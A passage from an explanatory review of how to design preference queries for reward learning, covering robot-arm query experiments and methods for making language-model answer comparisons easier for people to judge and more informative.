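| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The first few answers raise the weight from zero, and the score improves. But answers about one feature reveal little beyond the sign of its weight, so a run of consistent answers fits a weight of 0.9 at least as well as 0.5. If the robot keeps asking, it can end up worse than before the first query. The answers can't correct this, because the robot assumes that people ignored the laptop and the cup when answering. With two neglected features, the answers at least show how the two compare, which may be why the score didn't decline in that case.

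A robot without the informed prior also learns accidental weights on irrelevant objects, such as the apple, from the demonstrations. Answers about the person can't remove these weights.

The obvious remedy is to start with the neglected feature and then ask people to consider the others again. Merker and colleagues leave this for later work because they don't know when to make the switch or whether it would confuse people.

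As in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, extra features didn't confuse the simulated users, so explaining the question couldn't make their answers more reliable. The explanation did stop their answers from giving information about the other features, so the simulations measure the drawback of explaining much better than the benefit.

### What happened with real people

Twelve people each tried the standard and informed priors, both with and without explanations. In each of these four conditions, they answered 10 queries about a robot whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and 10 about one whose demonstrations had neglected the person. The demonstrations came from a simulation and were the same for everyone. Participants watched the two simulated paths side by side and could replay them as often as they liked.

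Both the informed prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward after 10 queries. Each helped about equally on its own, and combining them helped by more than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because the robot was then asking about the same feature that people were looking at.

| Condition | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prior | 24.7 | 2.75 |
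| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard prior with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations made the queries easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, and significantly reduced the workload. The informed prior helped the robot ask better-aimed questions, but it had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

With the standard prior, the robot learned less from simulated users when it explained its queries, but more from real people. The most likely reason is that real people struggle to weigh several features at once, and the explanation relieved them of this. However, the method also changes the robot's attention model whenever it adds an explanation, which affects the queries the robot picks. A condition that showed people the explanation without changing the model would reveal how much of the benefit came from the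 words.

The participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four versions, although the two with explanations had better average ranks. Some welcomed the explanations, but one was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. The last two comments match what went wrong in the simulations, where the robot learned about one feature at the expense of the balance between features.

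Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with the 12 people in their earlier study, who had moved a real arm to give new demonstrations after an explanation. Workload averaged 17.4 for the comparisons and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the difference was in physical effort. Without physical effort, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7, so there is little evidence that comparing paths takes less thought than demonstrating one.

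### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Setting most of the attention values to zero only works if people ignore those features. The robot changes how people answer, then relies on that change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues turned this into a general strategy in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). They tried to get people to answer the way the model assumes, whereas most researchers adjust the model to fit people's answers.

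Their participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move loses 1 point, hitting a sheep loses 50, picking up a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose each clip shows three moves. In clip A, the vehicle drives away from the destination but picks up a coin, while in clip B it heads straight toward the destination. Clip A scores −2 and clip B scores −3.

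Someone who judges by the total reward within the clip will pick A. This is the usual assumption, and it is built into the noisily rational model, which adds up features over a path. Someone who judges by regret, or how far a clip falls short of the best possible driving, will pick B. The two rules agree when both clips start in the same place and continue to the end of the task, at least if chance plays no part in what happens. The choice between them therefore matters most when people see short clips instead of complete paths.

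The researchers tried three ways to steer people towards one rule or the other. They displayed each clip's score or regret on screen, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. They also tested whether the training carried over to a new game with different rewards. The table shows how often people's answers matched the rule.

| Change | Target rule | Without the change | With the change |
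|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Total reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Total reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch games | Total reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train people, then switch games | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Total reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

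Displaying the quantities worked well for both rules, but a designer can't do this in practice because it requires knowing the reward that the system is trying to learn. Training is practical, but it about doubled the time people took to complete the study. People trained to use regret didn't apply it any more often in the new game. They found it harder to stay focused than people trained to use total reward, and rated themselves worse at the calculation.

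One easy change is to reword the question, which was ordinarily "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes raised people's agreement with the total-reward rule by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards the regret rule.

These percentages are fairly uncertain. The training and rewording experiments had only 9 or 10 people in each group, and the significance tests treated several hundred answers as independent, although each person gave about 50 of them. The rewording experiment also excluded 33 of its 60 participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. Ordinary annotators might respond less predictably than those who remained.

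Answers that fitted the model usually led to better learned rewards, but even these answers can teach the program little if the queries lack the necessary comparisons. People who learned the total-reward rule followed it closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers often performed badly. Most of the clips came from random moves, so few pairs showed one vehicle reaching the destination early while the other kept driving. The program needs such pairs to learn the rewards under the total-reward model. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated answers.

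### Do these methods clarify people's answers or change them?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. In their experiments, everyone learned the same scoring system before comparing any clips, so the underlying reward was fixed. The researchers also considered whether the training had just taught people the scoring system better. If so, the same group's answers should have fitted both rules best. Instead, each rule best fitted the answers of people who had been steered towards it, although the researchers accept that the training may also have taught people the scoring system a little better.

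But some people were following a rule they didn't fully endorse. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those who learned the total-reward rule rated it 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. The training had changed their answers as well as making them more consistent.

This doesn't have to mislead the learner if the system asks which clip has the higher score so far and treats the answer as a statement about that score. An accurate answer is then useful even to someone who prefers the other clip. The risk is greater outside a game, where people have no scoring system to consult. Someone with only a vague sense of how bad it is to pass near a laptop can't add up a score, and may give the answer they think the trainer expects.

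The effects of wording can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked some people which path they would prefer to start with. They meant the question to make people consider the outcome of each path, including luck, but the answers moved significantly closer to the regret rule, which judges decisions apart from luck.

The explanations in Merker and colleagues' study raise a similar concern. Suppose someone doesn't care how close the arm comes to the laptop. Their demonstrations will vary in that distance, so the robot will say it's uncertain about the laptop and ask them to focus on it. They may reasonably assume that the distance matters and pick the path farther from the laptop every time. The robot will then learn a preference they don't have. An "about equal" button would let them indicate that they don't care.

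The user study couldn't detect this problem, because the researchers told participants that both distances mattered and always named a feature that the demonstrations had neglected. A better test would let people keep their own preferences. Half could teach the robot with explanations and half without, and then everyone could make some new choices with no guidance. The researchers could then check how well each group's learned rewards predict those choices, without knowing anyone's true weights. Rewards learned with explanations should predict the choices better if explanations clarify preferences, and worse if they distort them.

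### What people infer from a robot's questions

An explanation tells people what the robot doesn't know. They may also want to know what it has already learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that in many interactive methods, people find this out only as a side effect of teaching. Habibian and colleagues chose queries partly to show people what the robot had learned.

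Their method needs a model of what people conclude from a question. It summarises the robot's knowledge as z, a list with two numbers for each feature: the average value in the behaviour that the robot would currently choose, and the spread around that average due to its uncertainty. It then summarises the question in the same way, using the average and spread of each feature across the options. The model assumes that people expect these to match:

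P(question given z) ∝ exp(−‖(question's averages and spreads) − z‖²).

In the dish-stacking example, suppose the robot is sure that the distance between the dishes should be 0 but is still unsure about the carrying height, which it estimates at 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. It could ask about two paths that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8. This question matches the robot's knowledge exactly. If the higher path also drops its dish 0.6 units away from the stack, the question makes the robot seem unsure about stacking too.

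In the model, a person who starts out undecided between these two explanations shifts only slightly after one question. Three clear questions raise their belief that the robot understands stacking to 63 percent, while three misleading ones lower it to 37 percent. Habibian and colleagues assume that people remember only the last few questions. In their simulations, remembering three was enough for people to improve their understanding, but those who remembered just one never did.

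To choose each query, the robot maximises

information gain + λ × b,

where b is how strongly the person would believe in the robot's actual state of knowledge after seeing the question, and λ sets how much this counts. As with the interpretability cost, the formula adds bits to something that isn't measured in bits, so the designer has to pick an exchange rate. The choice seems less delicate here. The researchers recommend λ = 1, but even at 0.5 the questions revealed more than those chosen for information alone.

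The balance also shifts during teaching. Information gain dominates early on, when the robot has much to learn. As the potential gain approaches zero, the second term dominates instead, and the questions increasingly show what the robot has learned.

With 100 simulated users in each of two tasks, the combined method taught the robot as fast as questions chosen only for information gain, and it showed users what the robot had learned as well as questions chosen only for that purpose did. The information-gain questions were no better than random ones at showing users what the robot knew, and the questions chosen only to reveal its knowledge taught the robot about as slowly as random ones. The two goals may be compatible because a robot can show that it is uncertain about height only by showing different heights, which also helps it learn. But the simulated users drew conclusions exactly as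 the robot's model predicted, so these results needed checking with people.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

In an online survey, 50 people watched sets of three questions from a robot arm and rated how well it understood each of three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball and whether it should finish above a bowl. On average, they correctly identified which preferences the robot was unsure about, whether there was one or two.

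A follow-up survey of another 50 people compared a robot that asked one-feature queries, varying either height or distance to the ball, with one that varied both in each question. People understood about equally well what each robot had learned. The survey covered only three preferences, so varying everything at once might become confusing with more.

Habibian and colleagues were surprised by this result, because some participants in their in-person studies had said that they didn't know which part of a question to focus on. A person might not know, for example, whether to choose a path with the right height or one that stacks the dishes correctly. The researchers suggest that a question can vary several features when the robot is showing what it knows, but should vary only one when the robot is trying to learn. They didn't test the one-feature rule, and a robot that followed it would struggle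 to learn how much height matters compared with stacking.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, answering eight questions per task with each method. They rated the combined method's questions as easier, more revealing and more focused than those chosen by information gain alone. They were about equally satisfied with the behaviour the robot learned with each method. This suggests that the revealing questions didn't slow learning much, although the study measured the result of the teaching rather than its speed, and with only ten people it could have missed a moderate loss.

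This understanding helped a second group of 10 people notice what the robot had failed to learn. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With the combined method, people noticed that the robot had learned where to put the cup but not which one to pick up, whereas with information gain alone they were unsure about everything.

In the stacking task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to a limit of 12 questions. The robot was usually ready after two to four. People who saw questions chosen by information gain never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12. With the combined method, they stopped after about six. The revealing questions halved the work because people could tell when they were finished. Nothing suggests that the robot learned more from each question.

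A robot might achieve the same saving more simply by announcing that it has learned enough or by showing the path it would now choose. The study tested neither alternative, but Merker and colleagues' earlier study of demonstrations gives some reason to doubt the second. In that study, people watched the robot carry out its current plan before teaching it further, and their new demonstrations were no more useful than those from people who had received no guidance. The learned reward fell slightly for both groups, by 0.016 and 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose, by 0.021, only when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. Watching one path doesn't reveal which parts of it the robot is sure about. But those participants needed to know what to teach next, and watching the robot may be more helpful to someone deciding when to stop.

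### Correcting what a teacher believes about the robot

In the largest study of showing people what a robot has learned, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), the person creates each pair of options as well as marking the better one. A robot that chooses its own two-option queries can gain at most one bit per answer on average, because it doesn't know what the answer will be. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which provides two bits.

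This works only if the teacher knows what the robot still has to learn. When several people in a household teach the same robot, each may waste time on lessons it has already had from someone else. Mirenzi and Admoni's robot therefore also shows the teacher a pair of arrangements and marks the one it prefers. It can either pick a pair that summarises its average belief, or keep track of what the teacher has seen and pick the pair that corrects the most outdated part of the teacher's understanding of what it has learned.

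In simulations with four teachers taking turns, the robot needed about 1.6 rounds of teaching per feature when it chose its own queries, and 0.8 when every teacher knew exactly what the robot had learned. Teachers who saw only their own lessons needed about 1.1, and the targeted corrections lowered this to 0.95. The plain summaries helped when there were 10 features, but not when there were 20 or more.

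The researchers then had 101 people teach a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person alternated with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The targeted corrections led to significantly better final alignment than plain summaries or no statements, but the effects were small, at 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations. When the researchers counted only the improvement from the participants' own lessons, the corrections still did better than no statements, but not significantly better than summaries.

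So what a robot shows people about its knowledge can affect what it learns, and the benefit depends on what they already believe. Participants again saw the correct arrangement in advance. They also took part in blocks where the robot chose the queries, but Mirenzi and Admoni didn't analyse those results, so the evidence that it's better to let people choose the queries comes only from the simulations.

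## What changes when the options are texts written by language models?

The robots in these studies had a list of features for every path, even if it was incomplete, but a language model's answers come without one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle. Answer A is a friendly numbered list of 250 words that gets the amount of vinegar wrong, and answer B is 80 words of plain, correct prose. They differ in length, tone, format and accuracy, and probably in dozens of smaller ways, because the model wrote each answer separately. If the person picks B, they may have spotted the error or may just like short answers.

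*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters have to read both texts, remember what each contains and work out which parts to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took about seven minutes to compare two long answers about news articles, reviews and other documents, and their choices agreed only moderately. One answer is rarely better in every respect, so most of these choices involve the kind of trade-off that Shubatt and Yang found hard for people.

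The learner has the same problem. It is usually a neural network that scores answers, and a preference label doesn't show which difference between two answers explains the choice. This can lead to the causal confusion that made a robot arm fold up and spin. Length is especially easy to pick up by mistake. When Wu trained reward models on labels that had been swapped at random half the time, which left no information about quality, the models still gave longer answers higher scores.

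### Finding out what differed

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that lists the differences between answers automatically. It turns each of the two answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. The result plays the role of Ψ, but people can't interpret it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this result from a limited set of features, only a few of which can be active at once.

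The researchers allowed 32 features for each data set, with an average of four active per pair. For each feature, a language model describes what separates the answers in five pairs where the feature is strong, such as the use of emojis. Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't fit. They chose an average of four because it gave clear, distinct features, so the number doesn't measure how many differences a reader would notice.

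To find out which features predict people's choices, the researchers fit this model to each one:

P(the person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γL))).

Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, and L is the difference in word count. The constant α allows for a general tendency to pick A. This is the noisily rational model again, with a feature that a program discovered.

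Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven collections of comparisons, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The table shows how some features changed an answer's predicted chance of being picked, with length held constant.

| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
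| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

In predicting choices, all the features together improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. Some raters had also written down their reasons. A language model judged that 60 percent of these matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33 percent for four inactive ones. So the stated reasons carry some information, although a match shows only that the answers differed in that way.

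The estimates don't show what caused the choices, as the researchers acknowledge. They control for length but not for the other features, so the effect of headings could partly reflect the better organised content that tends to come with them. Most of the raters placed themselves in the centre or on the left, and they seem to have rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because it had nothing to do with the question, not because they disliked the topic. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

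The method's most striking use was to correct training data. In the LMArena data, people often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 9 to 46 percent (guessing would score 25), and its other abilities didn't suffer. This made the model safer by overruling the raters, so it isn't a better way to learn what they wanted.

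Another experiment came closer to query design. Most raters in the Community Alignment data preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. The researchers learned each rater's weight on format from up to 16 of that rater's conversations. This improved predictions slightly, and with only a few conversations, predictions improved faster when the program picked pairs that differed strongly in format. The pairs still differed in other ways, but a learner can evidently benefit from choosing comparisons that differ strongly in one feature.

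The features also show which preferences a set of pairs could reveal. In the PRISM data set, 21 models wrote the answers independently, and the pairs differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, researchers asked a single model for four answers that reflected diverse values, and the pairs differed much more in content. A designer can check how the pairs differ before paying anyone to compare the answers.

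### Pairs that differ in less

A designer can also make the two answers more alike from the start. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this with a method called CLAIR. A small model, Llama-3-8B, answered 32,000 prompts, and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo improved each answer while changing as little as possible. The revision automatically counted as the preferred answer.

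The researchers then trained the small model on these pairs and on three alternatives. The table shows the average overlap in wording, as a share of all the words used in either answer, and the highest gain across training methods on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions.

| How the pair was made | Shared wording | Best gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the small model's answer | 43% | 7.65 |
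| The small model writes both answers | 39% | 4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes a separate answer, which wins | 24% | 2.45 |
| Other models write both answers | 18% | 2.70 |

The most useful comparison is between the first and third rows, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning answer in both. The small model learned much more from GPT-4 Turbo's revisions than from its separate answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to fewer irrelevant differences within each pair.

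But the revisions weren't very minimal. They shared only slightly more wording with the originals than two separate answers from the small model shared with each other. Their advantage over pairs of the small model's answers also shrank to 0.6 points on a later version of the benchmark, and those pairs did better on a second benchmark. No person labelled any of the training pairs, so the experiment measures how well a model learns from them but doesn't test whether they are easier for people to compare.

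Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to change one quality of an answer at a time. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. With the kettle, it might change only the amount of vinegar in answer B. The reward model learns to prefer the more accurate version. The researchers call the qualities that should matter causal attributes, to distinguish them from features like length that tend to accompany good answers.

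In theory, this should work well even with many irrelevant features. Srivastava and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of these features. But the proof assumes that a rewrite can change one attribute without affecting the irrelevant features, whereas a real rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer.

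The researchers therefore added pairs labelled as ties. They took two answers to one question, attached an unrelated question and trained the reward model to score both equally. Neither kettle answer helps someone who asked about Roman history, so their differences in length and format shouldn't matter there. For a score gap of Δ, the penalty is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

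which is smallest when Δ is zero.

With one base model, the full method reached 87.8 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 81.2 percent for ordinary training. Every version with ties did better than the version that used only the single-attribute pairs, so isolating one attribute didn't produce the full gain by itself. A language model again supplied the attributes, the rewrites and their labels, so the benchmark gains don't show whether people find such pairs easier to judge.

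People played a larger part in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment. Raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in an answer and said why. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, producing a chain of versions that each differed from the last by a single edit. Raters disliked 4.7 passages per answer on average. Marking up and comparing two answers took 455 seconds, only 9 percent longer than comparing them without marking them.

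This let the researchers test whether a model learned more from single edits than from several edits at once. Four people compared answers from the resulting models, and these comparisons produced an Elo score for each model, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
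| Original answer and the version with every edit | 277 | 1612 |
| Versions one edit apart, from anywhere in the chain | 277 | 1620 |
| All versions one edit apart | 1,303 | 1634 |

Using raters' comments to revise answers worked better than having raters rank separate answers. But splitting the revision into single edits made no clear difference. With the same number of pairs, single edits scored 8 points higher than making every edit at once, which is far less than the uncertainty in the scores. The model apparently learned well from pairs with several changes when all the changes were meant as improvements.

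Nearly identical pairs can also cause problems in training. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model, sometimes collapsed on the single-edit pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues got their results with one of the alternatives D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed.

The raters' comments determined what changed in the revised versions. The researchers assumed that each edit was an improvement and did not ask people to compare the results. They note, however, that a half-revised answer could be worse than the original because its parts no longer fit together.

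### How people judge answers that differ in one feature

Human labels on controlled pairs are much rarer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected them for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it again. People compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair.

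The researchers report how well these people agreed, after removing pairs with no majority for either answer. A unanimous pair counts as 100 percent and a two-to-one majority as 67 percent, so people who guessed between the two answers would average 75 percent. The last column shows our calculation of how many of the remaining pairs were unanimous.

| Feature that differed | Reported agreement | Unanimous pairs |
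|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 86% | 57% |
| List formatting | 81% | 42% |
| Jargon | 77% | 32% |
| Flattery | 74% | 22% |
| Length | 72% | 16% |

People agreed on the length and flattery pairs no more often than if they had guessed. They could presumably see that one answer was longer, but that didn't settle which was better. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, since different people judged each pair. The high agreement on vagueness is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers judged those pairs and knew what they were testing.

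The same people didn't judge any ordinary pairs, so we can't tell whether isolating a feature made them more consistent, but it may have changed which answers won. Answers with jargon beat answers without it 54 percent of the time in a sample of ordinary training data, while in the controlled pairs the majority preferred the version with more jargon only 21 percent of the time.

Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary answers, while the rewrites added it for no reason. One rewrite, for example, says that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of saying that it helps to maintain healthy blood pressure. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features also stand out more when they are isolated. Either way, a reward model trained on the ordinary pairs could learn to favor jargon. Reward models trained on those pairs chose the version with more jargon about 48 percent of the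 time.

Even with these controlled pairs, a person may not notice the intended difference. *LLMAdBench* (2026) checked this directly. Its 12 raters compared versions of a chatbot's response with the same advertisement in different positions. They had to say which version showed the advertisement earlier and identify its text, and the researchers replaced any record that failed this check. Studies of robot queries could do something similar, for example by asking which path came closer to the laptop before asking which one the person prefers.

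### Making a complicated pair easier to read

Researchers can also change how the answers are displayed without changing their text. The DxHF interface by Shi and colleagues uses a language model to break each answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. It fades the claims that are less relevant to the question and links similar claims across the two answers. In the kettle example, a rater would see the two amounts of vinegar linked. The full texts stay on the screen, and raters can hide the claims.

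Shi and colleagues tested the interface with 160 people, who each made five comparisons with it and five without it. The participants' choices matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF 66.3 percent of the time with the interface and 61.6 percent without. Among people who were less than fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with the interface.

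The gain in accuracy may justify the extra time. If we treat the existing labels as correct, an answer with 61.6 percent accuracy carries about 0.04 bits of information and one with 66.3 percent carries about 0.08. The interface would then provide more information per minute if a plain comparison takes more than about 18 seconds, which seems likely for texts of at least five sentences. But the doubling is uncertain because the gain in accuracy was only just statistically significant.

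The existing labels are also an unreliable standard. Wu's participants matched labels from the same data set only 56 percent of the time, and Wu cites 63 percent agreement between the data set's researchers and its raters. Someone who disagrees with a label may have different priorities rather than be mistaken. The interface may therefore have helped people see what was in the answers, or it may have drawn their attention to whatever the original raters valued.

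In a follow-up with 36 people, Shi and colleagues removed either the links or the fading. Accuracy was 66.7 percent with both features, 65.7 percent without the links and 63 percent without the fading. People also rated the version with both features as the most useful. The differences in accuracy are small for so few people, but they fit the Dutch health survey, where colour helped people find the differences that remained after attribute overlap.

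The interface makes comparisons easier for the rater. But according to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a later account of the project, the rater's final feedback is still a single choice between the answers, so the learner gets no information about which claim mattered. The program could also record which linked claims the rater considered decisive, which would turn the comparison into a feature query.

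*PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes an interface that collects some of this information. Raters compare two long responses from an AI assistant and tick boxes to show whether each one leaks private information or leaves out something needed. After they submit their first judgment, a language model lists what appears in one response but not the other. The delay keeps the list from influencing the first judgment, but it also means the list can't make that judgment easier.

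The program also warns raters when their answers seem inconsistent, for instance if they prefer the only response they marked as leaking sensitive information. Raters can dismiss the warning, which matters because a person might reasonably accept a small leak in exchange for a much more useful response.

### Trade-offs and overall quality

A pair can't reveal such a trade-off if one answer is just an improved version of the other. Nearly everyone would prefer answer A with the vinegar corrected, but their choices wouldn't show how much extra reading they would accept for a correct answer. Measuring that requires a choice between a long, correct answer and a short one with a mistake. Single-attribute pairs have the same limit as error-free answers to one-feature queries.

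Srivastava and colleagues kept the original pairs in the training data alongside the controlled ones. This compromise is sensible because ordinary pairs contain real trade-offs, while controlled pairs help the learner attribute a preference to the right quality. How many of each to include is an open question and probably depends on who supplies the labels. People would have to read every controlled pair, whereas a language model can produce thousands for little money.

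Controlled pairs also fix the context in which a feature is tested. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Adding jokes to answers and testing them on only one of these audiences would give a clear result that doesn't hold for the other.

Closeness is another concern if people label controlled pairs, because two versions of an answer may be almost equally good. Wu swapped 30 percent of the labels in a training set, either on the pairs that a reward model scored closest together or on those it scored furthest apart. Errors on the close pairs reversed 40 percent of the smaller model's preferences, compared with 23 percent for errors on the clear ones. A small edit therefore needs to change something people care about, or labeling mistakes could reverse many of a model's preferences.

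Splitting an answer into claims can hide a different kind of flaw. Each step for descaling the kettle could be correct while the answer as a whole is patronising, repetitive or hard to follow. One of Shi and colleagues' participants liked the detailed analysis but warned that "you do not read the text as a whole". The researchers agree that the interface suits factual and practical questions better than judgments of tone, style or coherence. They asked people only which answer was more helpful, so the study doesn't show whether focusing on claims made raters worse at noticing those qualities.
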